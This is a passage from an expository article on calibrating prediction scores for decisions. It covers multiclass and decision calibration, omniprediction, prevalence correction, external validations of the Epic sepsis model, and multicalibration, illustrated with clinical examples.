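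On average, rankECE is at most the squared ECE, and it is zero only for a calibrated model. The average gap between the two is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the model's error rises and falls along the scale. This gap is negligible when the error varies smoothly. But if the error flips direction from one patient to the next, rankECE can be close to zero even for a badly miscalibrated model, as the impossibility result implies.

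Binned estimates depend on how many bins the analyst picks. Too few bins average away real errors. With too many, chance differences look like miscalibration: for a calibrated model with evenly spread scores and 20 patients per bin, the expected squared error is about 0.008, equivalent to a typical gap of 9 percentage points, however large the sample. Chatterjee and Barber compared the methods on simulated data and on four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE came closer to the reference value than the binned estimates did. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two. (The reference for the reviews was itself a corrected binned estimate, from 50,000 reviews.)

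RankECE also gives a quick test of perfect calibration. With evenly spread scores and 10,000 cases, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level when rankECE is above 0.003, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 5.5 points. With 1,000 cases, the gap has to be about 10 points for the test to reject. A model that passes may still have errors that matter. Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is at most twice the square root of the squared ECE, so some user could lose up to 0.11 from a gap of 5.5 points.

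### Acting on a known error bound

Suppose a clinic knows only that the scores are wrong by at most some amount, not in which direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, suggest choosing the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the net benefit the clinic loses by using a given cut-off instead of the best one in hindsight. The worst case covers every population and predictor within the error bound, so the chosen cut-off depends only on that bound and the clinic's own threshold.

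Their example is a treatment with a threshold of 5%. If the scores are calibrated, the clinic should not treat a patient who scores 4%. But if any score may be off by up to 7 percentage points, the true rate among patients who score 4% is somewhere between 0% and 11%. With harm and benefit scaled to add up to 1, as before, the clinic loses 0.05 per patient if it treats them and the rate is 0%. It loses 0.06 per patient if it doesn't treat them and the rate is 11%, so treating is the safer choice.

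At a score of 3%, the true rate is between 0% and 10%, so the worst-case regret is 0.05 whether the clinic treats or not. The clinic should therefore lower its cut-off from 5% to 3%, which reduces its worst-case regret from 0.07 to 0.05. In general, if the threshold t is smaller than the maximum error α, the new cut-off is 2t − α, or zero if that is negative. If the maximum error is 10 points, the clinic, with its 5% threshold, should ignore the model and treat everybody.

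The cut-off stays where it was if α is no larger than t and t is at least α below 100%. It changes when α is larger than t because a true rate can't fall below zero. A 4% score can overstate the risk by at most 4 points, but it can understate it by the full 7. At a threshold of 30%, errors of 7 points are possible in both directions, so the worst cases balance at the original threshold. Clinics A, B and C would change their cut-offs only if scores could be wrong by more than 10, 30 and 35 points respectively. The adjustment mainly applies to cheap, safe treatments for rare and serious events.

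Rothblum and Yona derive formulas for the adjusted cut-off from a bound on either the largest error at any score or the ECE. They tested the method on predictions of adverse events after traumatic brain injury and found realistic cases where the adjusted cut-off increased net benefit. A clinic that knows the direction of the error can do better. If it knows that a model overestimates risk, as the pooled cohort equations did for the Black men in MESA, it should correct the scores, because lowering the cut-off would make the overtreatment worse. The method also needs a bound on the error, and when a model's scores can take any value, no sample can bound the error at every exact score. A clinic can get a usable bound by rounding the scores, checking the event rate in each bin, and applying the adjusted cut-off to the rounded scores.

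## Weaker guarantees when there are many possible outcomes

So far the outcome has been yes or no. A model that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs divides its probability among several diseases, so its output for each patient is a list of numbers that add up to 1. The theorem still holds for such lists, but a developer can rarely collect enough data to check that the lists are calibrated. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that need less data and still protect most users.

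### Why full calibration needs too much data

A model is fully calibrated if, among all the patients who receive the same list of probabilities, the share with each diagnosis equals the probability listed for it. This is hard to test when there are many possible lists. If a developer rounds probabilities to steps of 5%, a yes/no model has 21 possible scores, but a model with seven diagnoses has 230,230 possible lists. In a test on 10,000 patients, most of those lists would never appear, and many others would appear only once.

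Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no test avoids this. They take a set of lists that are all far apart, with the number of lists growing exponentially with the number of classes, and compare two populations. In one, patients with the same list have different diagnoses in exactly the stated proportions, so the model is calibrated. In the other, all patients with the same list have the same diagnosis. A tester can't tell the populations apart until two patients have the same list. The number of patients this takes is roughly the square root of the number of lists, so it also grows exponentially. The proof also rules out estimating the distance from calibration, which developers can do when the outcome is yes or no.

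### Top-label and classwise calibration

Many developers check calibration only for the class to which the model gives the highest probability. A model has top-label calibration if this class is correct 80% of the time when its predicted probability is 80%, and likewise for every other probability. Zhao and colleagues, who call this confidence calibration, prove that it is exactly what one kind of user needs. This user either names a class or abstains, and loses nothing for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and b for abstaining. The best response is to name the most likely class if its predicted probability is above 1 − b. For example, a user who loses 0.2 by abstaining should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

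Some researchers reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each class the model names. Suppose a model answers "mole, 80%" and "melanoma, 80%" equally often, and is right 95% of the time when it answers "mole" and 65% of the time when it answers "melanoma". It passes the looser test, because the average is 80%, but fails the stricter one. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives a recalibration method for the stricter condition, which fits a separate correction for each named class.

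Even the stricter version can mislead a clinician who is worried about one rare cancer. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of a mole, 9% of some other harmless growth and 1% of melanoma. In fact 900 have moles, 20 have other harmless growths and 80 have melanoma. The model is top-label calibrated, because its top label, "mole", is right 90% of the time, as predicted. A clinician with a biopsy threshold of 5% for melanoma sends everyone home without a biopsy, expecting to miss 10 melanomas, but misses 80. A 5% threshold implies that a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so missing 80 is as bad as doing 1,520 needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone would have meant only 920 needless ones.

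Classwise calibration would have exposed the error. It requires each class's probability to be calibrated on its own, so that 1% of patients with a 1% score for melanoma have it. Zhao and colleagues show that it serves users who care about one class at a time. These users declare the class present or absent, or abstain, and decide for themselves how much false alarms and misses matter.

It does not serve users who act on a group of classes. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated, but whose total for "cat or dog" is not. The same can happen with two skin cancers. In this hypothetical model, three equally large groups of patients receive different lists:

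| Group | | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Mole | Keratosis | Either cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stated | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| | true | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | stated | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| | true | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | stated | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| | true | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Every class is calibrated. For instance, groups 1 and 2 both have a 40% score for melanoma, and their true rates of 30% and 50% average 40%. But a surgeon who removes any lesion with a cancer risk above 70% operates on group 1, where the risk is only 60%. A surgeon with a threshold of 55% leaves groups 2 and 3 alone but should operate on both.

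### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues' own proposal is decision calibration, which requires the lists to be right only in ways that affect somebody's decision. The developer first chooses a class of cost functions. Write q for the model's list, Y for the real diagnosis and Ŷ for an imaginary diagnosis drawn at random with the probabilities in q. The model is decision calibrated if

E[cost(δ(q), Ŷ)] = E[cost(δ(q), Y)]

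for every cost function in the class and every rule δ that is the best response to some cost function in the class. The left side is the average cost that a user calculates from the lists alone, and the right side is the real average cost.

This gives each user in the class the two guarantees described earlier, no regret and an accurate estimate of the average cost. No regret is weaker here, because it means only that no other user's rule would have served them better than their own best response. The developer can advertise the class, and a clinic can check whether its costs belong to it. Top-label, classwise and full calibration are special cases, each with a different class of users.

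Zhao and colleagues recommend calibrating for all users with at most K actions, whatever their loss functions. An action's expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so choosing the best action divides the possible lists into up to K regions with flat boundaries. The model is decision calibrated for these users if, for every such division, the average list in each region matches the actual shares of diagnoses there. A clinic that only chooses whether to treat has two regions, each with many patients. The number of records needed to check all the divisions together grows polynomially with the number of classes and actions, rather than exponentially.

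Any one of these users loses little. A clinic can replace each patient's list with the average list of all the patients for whom it would choose the same action. Zhao and colleagues prove that the resulting model is fully calibrated, has at most K different lists, and leads to the same decisions as before.

To repair an existing model, the developer needs a set of labelled cases and a tolerance ε, and proceeds as follows:

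1. Find the division into K regions where the average lists differ most from the actual shares of diagnoses.
2. In each region, subtract the average list from the actual shares. If melanoma averages 20% on the lists but 30% of the patients have it, the difference for melanoma is 10 points.
3. Add these differences to every list in the region, adjusting the results if necessary so that they remain valid probabilities.
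4. Repeat until no division shows an error above ε.

Each round lowers the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the procedure stops after on the order of K/ε² rounds. The repaired model's squared error is also no higher than the original model's, apart from sampling error.

The first step is the hardest. Zhao and colleagues let each list belong partly to several regions, which makes the boundaries gradual, and then search by gradient descent, which can miss the worst division. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can complete this step in time polynomial in the number of classes, even for users with two actions. A developer may therefore have enough data to establish decision calibration but not enough computing time.

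Gopalan and colleagues suggest projected smooth calibration, which checks only gradual boundaries, not sharp ones. It ensures that the total probability a model assigns to any group of classes, such as all the cancers, is close to the probability given by some calibrated yes/no model. For a fixed error α, the running time is polynomial in the number of classes, but the exponent grows like 1/α, so high precision takes a lot of computation.

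### Tests on skin lesions and everyday images

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on HAM10000, a public set of skin-lesion images in seven categories. They trained a neural network that was about 90% accurate, and kept 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, with losses suggested by medical knowledge, the actual loss was generally much higher than the loss calculated from the original model, but the two nearly matched after recalibration.

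Another test used 500 randomly drawn cost functions, each with three actions. About five rounds of repair reduced both the average and the largest gap between calculated and real costs. Both gaps shrank more than they did with Dirichlet calibration, a standard method of recalibrating all the classes together. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users had a more accurate estimate of what their decisions would cost.

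ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes, was a harder test. With 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, the method still narrowed the gap, but less than with fewer classes, and it overfit more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average and squared error fell by 0.0017. Dirichlet calibration did much worse with 1,000 classes than with 10. Random cost functions test the method broadly, but few real users have costs like these, so the average gap is weak evidence about any particular hospital.

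### Threshold calibration for continuous outcomes

Some outcomes are quantities, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A forecast is then a probability distribution. The usual check is average calibration, which requires the real stay to be shorter than the forecast's median half the time, shorter than its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. Errors can cancel here too, so the forecasts may pass even if half the patients tend to stay longer than forecast and the other half shorter. A hospital that books a new patient whenever a current one is likely to leave within three days could still be overbooked if patients with short forecasts tend to stay longer than predicted.

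Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, require average calibration within the groups that such a hospital would form. For every cut-off (such as three days) and every probability α, it must hold both among patients whose forecast chance of leaving by the cut-off is at most α and among the rest. They prove that when users have two actions, and costs that depend only on which side of a cut-off the outcome falls, this is exactly what those users need to calculate their costs correctly. To achieve it, the developer finds the cut-off and probability with the largest error, splits the patients at that point, recalibrates each part and repeats.

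A test of the method on MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records, simulated hospitals with 50 cut-offs and 50 cost ratios. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between calculated and real costs more than average calibration did, and the real costs stayed about the same or fell.

Full calibration of the distributions, the stronger guarantee in theory, sometimes did worse than no recalibration. When the forecasts came from a flexible family of distributions, it widened the gap and raised the real costs. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few patients had similar forecasts for the corrections to work on new patients. With limited data, a developer may therefore serve users better by aiming for the weaker guarantee.

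### Acting on a partial guarantee

Decision calibration gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem does, so a clinic might reasonably ask whether it should still trust the lists. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) answers this for a cautious user who knows only the developer's guarantee. This user considers every pattern of true rates consistent with the guarantee and chooses the rule with the highest worst-case average payoff.

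If the guarantee is full calibration, the only pattern of outcomes consistent with it is that the scores are the true probabilities, so the user chooses the best action for those scores. If there is no guarantee, the user ignores the model and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Most guarantees fall in between, and the user should then choose the best action for an adjusted probability, which Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute.

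If the model is decision calibrated for this user, the adjustment disappears and the cautious rule is best response. The proof is short:

1. One consistent possibility is that every score is true. In that case no rule beats best response, so no rule can guarantee more than best response would earn there.
2. The average payoff of best response depends only on the average outcome among the cases that get each action. Decision calibration fixes those averages, so best response earns the same amount under every consistent pattern.
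3. Best response therefore guarantees the most that any rule can.

In the three-group model from earlier sections, a guarantee made for one clinic's decision may not help another clinic. Suppose the developer guarantees only what clinic B needs, namely that scores below 30% are right on average and so are scores above 30%. Clinic A, whose threshold is 10%, cannot rely on this guarantee. The 5% and 20% groups have an average rate of 10.6%, and as far as clinic A knows, that could be the true rate in both. The cautious choice is to treat everyone, as clinic A would do without a model.

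A developer can cover a list of known users by checking the scores for each user's actions in turn. Training alone provides some guarantees. For example, a neural network whose last layer is linear, fully trained on squared error, has errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions. Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious rule for this guarantee on two data sets. In one, the user sets staffing from a forecast of daily bicycle rentals, and in the other, the user chooses how much to invest from a forecast of Californian house values. The table shows average payoffs on ordinary test data and on outcomes that the researchers altered, within the limits of the guarantee, to lower the payoff of best response as much as possible.

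| Data | Ordinary: best response | Ordinary: cautious rule | Altered: best response | Altered: cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| House values | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious approach did 2 to 4% worse on ordinary data and 5 to 7% better on the altered data. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely such harmful outcomes are, which the experiment can't show because the researchers constructed them.

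### Utility calibration

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) checks the user's payoff instead of the probabilities. For each case, the user calculates an expected payoff from the model's list of probabilities. The utility calibration error is the largest difference between average expected and real payoffs over any range of expected payoffs, after each difference is weighted by the share of cases in its range. This is the cutoff calibration error of the previous section, applied to payoffs.

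If a missed melanoma counts as a loss of 1, the clinician who sent 1,000 patients home expected a loss of 0.01 per patient but the actual loss was 0.08, so the error is 0.07. A developer who knows the clinician's payoffs can measure this error with a precision that doesn't depend on the number of classes. A low error means that the user's expectations are reliable, but the user's decisions may still not be the best available. A clinic might correctly expect a poor result from tablets without learning that an operation would have been better.

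When there are many possible users, it is generally too hard to compute which one is worst off. But for some broad families of payoffs, one moderately sized test set can give reliable answers about any given user. Hegazy and colleagues therefore also recommend sampling many payoffs and reporting the distribution of errors. They compared recalibration methods on an ImageNet classifier. The table's last column shows the worst utility calibration error among users who care about a single class or about whether the true class is among the model's top few.

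| Method | Squared error | Top-label error | Worst utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching for these users | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Patching has an advantage in the last column because it repairs exactly the errors measured there. The methods ranked differently on 1,500 payoffs drawn at random from each of two wider families. Vector scaling was best for users whose payoff depends on how highly the model ranks the true class, and worst for users who attach a fixed payoff to each class. So a developer can't choose the best recalibration method without some idea of who the users are.

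Errors can also cancel within a single user's payoff. In *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) consider diagnoses arranged in a tree, with disease groups that divide into levels of severity. A model might overstate the chance of cancer and understate the chance that a cancer is aggressive, so that one clinic's expected payoff is still correct. Another clinic that needs only the chance of cancer would be misled. Futami and colleagues measure the error at each branch before adding the branches up, so the developer can also see which part of the model to correct.

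### Omniprediction

A model that gives everyone the same list can meet all these guarantees. Omniprediction excludes such models when better rules are available. The developer chooses a family of losses and a benchmark class of rules, such as all small decision trees. A model is an omnipredictor if every user with a loss in the family can convert its scores into actions that do almost as well as the best benchmark rule for that loss. A clinic then has little to gain from training a small tree for its own loss, even though the tree could use everything in the patient's record and not just the score.

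*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea and showed how to build such a model for all convex losses that don't change too abruptly, without knowing in advance which loss a user has. The method uses multicalibration (calibration within many overlapping groups), which the next section covers. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to many classes.

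Adding losses to the family raises the regret bound only slightly. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) cites algorithms for finite families of bounded losses. The total regret of these algorithms over T rounds grows like √(T log(number of rules × number of losses)), ignoring smaller factors. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 losses, ten times as many losses would raise this bound by 8%.

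An omnipredictor need not be calibrated, however, and *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that it need not even match the overall event rate. Suppose the benchmark contains only "treat everyone" and "treat nobody", and a model gives 40% to the half of patients who never have the event and 80% to the half who always do. Every clinic does at least as well as it would with the better of the two rules, but the average score is 60% when the true rate is 50%, so clinics that use these scores to plan their budgets will get the budgets wrong.

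Jessica doubted in 2024 that developers could achieve multicalibration or omniprediction in practice, because both seem to need a lot of data and researchers had published few experiments.

### What the developer has to know about the users

The guarantees differ in how much the developer has to know about future users:

| Guarantee | What the developer has to know or assume |
|---|---|
| Full calibration | nothing |
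| Decision calibration | the largest number of actions any user has |
| Top-label calibration | users only name the likeliest class or abstain |
| Classwise calibration | each user's costs depend on one class |
| Threshold calibration | users have two actions and one cut-off |
| Utility calibration | users' payoffs, or a family that contains them |
| Omniprediction | a family of losses and the rules users would otherwise adopt |

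Decision calibration keeps most of the separation between developer and user. A developer can't foresee what each clinic will consider a bad result, but can safely guess that few clinics choose among more than, say, ten treatments for a skin lesion. Utility calibration keeps less of that separation because someone has to specify the payoffs before the test. A clinic can run the test itself with its own payoffs if the developer shares the model's outputs and the true outcomes for a set of test cases.

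The number of actions also matters when forecasts come one after another and an opponent may pick the outcomes. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method for forecasts with few possible outcomes. It keeps swap regret low for all users at once, even when the number of actions they have is unknown, though users with more actions get a weaker guarantee. The paper's method for many outcomes requires a limit on the number of actions and takes much more computing time.

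Knowing the decision exactly doesn't always help. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, simulated an automatic controller that plans its actions from forecasts, and compared two equally flexible ways of correcting those forecasts. A correction tailored to the controller's decisions cut its expected cost by 2.6%, while a general correction cut it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. Preciado also shows that a guarantee for one controller's decisions can fail when some situations become more common than they were in testing, even if the forecasts and the controller stay the same.

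## When the patients differ from those the model was built on

The theorem's second premise is that the user's patients come from the population on which the model is calibrated. A hospital that buys a model may see older patients than the developer did, send its hardest cases elsewhere or record diagnoses differently. Any of these can change how often patients with a score of 20% have the event, so a model that was calibrated on the developer's patients can be miscalibrated on the hospital's.

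### Correcting for a different event rate

Suppose a model is calibrated in a population where 10% of people have a disease, and a clinic starts using it on patients of whom only 3% have the disease. If the prevalence (the share of people with the disease) is the only difference between the two places, a clinic patient who scores 20% has a real risk of about 6.5%.

The calculation uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

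1. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds for a patient about whom nothing is known are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25, so this patient's symptoms and test results multiplied the odds by 2.25.
2. At a prevalence of 3%, the starting odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.070, which is a probability of 6.5%.

In general, if π₁ is the prevalence where the model is calibrated and π₂ is the prevalence at the clinic,

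corrected odds = original odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

The correction assumes that people with the disease have the same mix of symptoms and test results in both places, and that people without it do too. Suppose the clinic sees less disease because its patients are younger, and the model already takes age into account. The model then gives most of them low scores, and a patient who scores 20% has a risk of 20%. Lowering that score to 6.5% would adjust for age twice.

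The three-group model shows how much the two cases differ. Its scores of 5%, 20% and 60% are calibrated in a population where 20.5% of patients have the event. The table describes two clinics where only 10% have it.

| Score | Only prevalence differs: true rate | Patients per 1,000 | Only patient mix differs: true rate | Patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 550 | 5% | 800 |
| 20% | 9.7% | 301 | 20% | 150 |
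| 60% | 39.3% | 149 | 60% | 50 |

A user with a threshold of 10% should leave the middle group untreated in one clinic and treat it in the other. The user can't identify the clinic from the overall event rate, which is 10% in both, but can get a hint from the number of patients at each score, even before any outcomes are known. Counting events at each score is safer, because a real clinic may differ in both ways at once or in other ways, such as having milder cases or staff who measure blood pressure differently.

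The clinic may also define the event differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, and the same model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94. A change in prevalence alone wouldn't change the AUC, because the AUC only compares patients who have the event with patients who don't. The definitions must therefore pick out different kinds of patient, and the odds formula can't convert a probability under one definition into a probability under another.

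### The first Epic sepsis model

The model that Dutta and colleagues tested comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a hospital can set a cut-off above which staff get an alert. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests at 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. In one of these tests, at the University of Michigan, a cut-off of 6 caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong,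 Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several outside tests found poor calibration as well as poor discrimination. A hospital could have corrected the calibration from its own records, but that would not have raised the AUC much.

The model did worst where sepsis was most common. In Patel and colleagues' figures, its AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and reached 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis look much like patients with it. The odds formula can't correct for this, since it adjusts for how many patients have sepsis and not for how ill the other patients are.

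Epic and its critics also defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis imprecise. Wong and colleagues mention that using antibiotics as an input may also have contributed to the model's disappointing results. The model could score a patient highly because a doctor already suspected an infection.

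The time allowed for the event matters too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 7.6% developed sepsis within the next six hours, but 31.4% had sepsis at some point in their stay. Half of that 31.4% already had sepsis when the alert came. A hospital has to settle which event a score refers to, and over what period, before it can check whether the score is calibrated.

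### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each adjusted it first. For each system, they found the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

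| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off for 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every system. But if Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory copied Michigan's 14, it would get more false alarms.

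Different cut-offs don't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. The cut-off that catches 60% of cases depends on how high the septic patients score. A calibrated model that separates patients poorly gives most of them scores close to the average, so its cut-off has to be low. Michigan had both the lowest AUC and the lowest cut-off. Each system had also adjusted the model separately, so these are in effect four different models.

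Comparing each cut-off with the last column is more informative. If the score were a calibrated probability of sepsis during the stay, at least 37% of the flagged patients at Emory would have had sepsis, because they all scored 37 or more, but only 25% did. The gap was larger at MetroHealth, where the cut-off was 35 and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan the two figures almost matched. The score therefore can't be read as a percentage risk for the whole stay at Emory or MetroHealth.

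Even this comparison isn't quite a test of calibration, because the model scores each patient many times and flags the patient after one high score. A score that happens to be too high is therefore more likely to trigger a flag, so a model whose scores are right on average at any given time could still show a gap. Wong and colleagues published calibration plots for each system in a supplement, but their article gives no figure for calibration error.

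The score may not be meant as a probability. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) say much the same in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the unadjusted version at three hospitals near Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among patients whose score reached 25, 14.5% had sepsis. Of the individual predictions at 25 or above, only 4% were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

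Dutta and colleagues trained the new version on about 250,000 local visits, then measured its calibration by dividing its scores by 100 and comparing them with what happened. The ECE was 0.05 for the definition of sepsis used in training. That is large when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, since giving every patient a score of 2.9% would have had an ECE of zero. Scores that were too low can account for at most 2.9 percentage points of the error, because a score can't fall below zero, so at least 2.1 points must come from scores that were too high. Errors of that size matter to a user with a threshold of 5%.

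A hospital can still use the score by choosing a cut-off based on how many alerts its nurses can handle. But it can't calculate the cut-off from the harm of a needless work-up and the benefit of early treatment, as the threshold rule would allow if the score were calibrated.

### Groups within a population

A model can also be calibrated for a whole population but wrong for the patients of one clinic within it. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of an event. Sixty live in a city, and 6 of them have the event. The other 40 live in the countryside, and 14 of them have it. The model is calibrated for the whole group, because 20 of the 100 have the event, but the real rate is 10% in the city and 35% in the countryside. A rural clinic that treats patients whose risk is above 30% would leave these patients untreated when it should treat them.

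Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of a long list of possibly overlapping groups. If a model is calibrated for both city and rural patients, its scores will stay calibrated at a clinic with any mixture of the two, provided that the clinic's patients resemble others in their group. The guarantee therefore covers some population changes that nobody foresaw.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Multicalibration* (2018), with a procedure for correcting an existing model. In outline:

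1. List the groups, such as women, people over 70 and people with diabetes, and round the scores to a limited number of levels.
2. For each group and score level with enough patients, compare the score with the observed event rate.
3. If the gap is larger than some tolerance, add it to the scores of the patients concerned. In the example, rural patients at 20% move up to 35%.
4. Repeat until no large gaps remain. Correcting the scores of women may unsettle those of people with diabetes, so one pass is rarely enough.

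As in the repair procedure for decision calibration, every correction lowers the squared error, so the loop must end. If a share s of all patients have scores that are wrong by g on average, correcting them lowers the squared error by s × g². With groups of at least 1% of patients and gaps of at least 5 percentage points, each round lowers it by at least 0.000025. A model that starts with a squared error of 0.12 therefore needs at most 4,800 rounds, and usually far fewer. This calculation assumes the observed rates are exact. With real data, chance differences in small groups look like errors, so the developer needs many patients in each group and fresh patients for the final test.

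Barda, Yona and colleagues applied a version of the procedure to two risk scores at Clalit, a large Israeli health insurer, in *Addressing Bias in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2021). The scores were the pooled cohort equations for heart risk and FRAX for bone fractures. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes the design. The study included 1,021,041 patients for the heart score and 1,116,324 for the fracture score, grouped by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 patients in each group. The researchers corrected the scores on 70% of the patients and tested the corrected scores on the rest.

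Before the correction, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. The correction reduced the between-group variance in the ratio of predicted to observed events by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. This is strong evidence that the method works when a health system has a million records. But the test patients belonged to the same insurer, so the study doesn't show that the corrected scores would stay well calibrated elsewhere.

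The choice of groups matters as much as the procedure, because a developer who lists only sex and race will not look for errors in other groups. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* tested the pooled cohort equations and a score for irregular heartbeat in three data sets covering millions of people. Calibration was consistently worse for the youngest and oldest patients and for people with some existing illnesses, such as heart failure.

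*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) partly answers Jessica's complaint that year that there were few experiments on multicalibration. It compared methods on tables, images and text. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and ordinary recalibration sometimes achieved much of what multicalibration post-processing did. Post-processing helped most when the original model was badly calibrated. The Clalit scores don't fit this pattern, since they were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. One difference is that other institutions had built those scores on other populations. A hospital that imports a model therefore has more reason to check calibration within groups than a developer who tests a model on patients like those it was trained on.

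### Training for the worst-off hospital

Several hospitals could instead train one model together. If the developer minimises the average loss, the model may do badly at a small hospital with unusual patients. The developer could also minimise the largest loss at any hospital, a form of multi-distribution learning. Verma and colleagues show that this limits the loss at every hospital but does not ensure that the model is calibrated at each one.

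Suppose three hospitals have patients with identical records, but the event occurs in 50% of them at the first hospital, 40% at the second and 20% at the third. The hospital isn't an input to the model, so the model must give all these patients the same score. A score of 50% has the smallest worst-case squared error. The last two columns show the loss per patient for a user with a threshold of 40%, who counts a needless treatment as 0.4 and a missed patient as 0.6.

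| True rate | Score | Squared error | Cost of treating everyone | Cost of treating nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The score is exact at one hospital, 10 points too high at another and 30 points too high at the third. But the squared errors are equal, so the developer could report that the model works equally well at all three.

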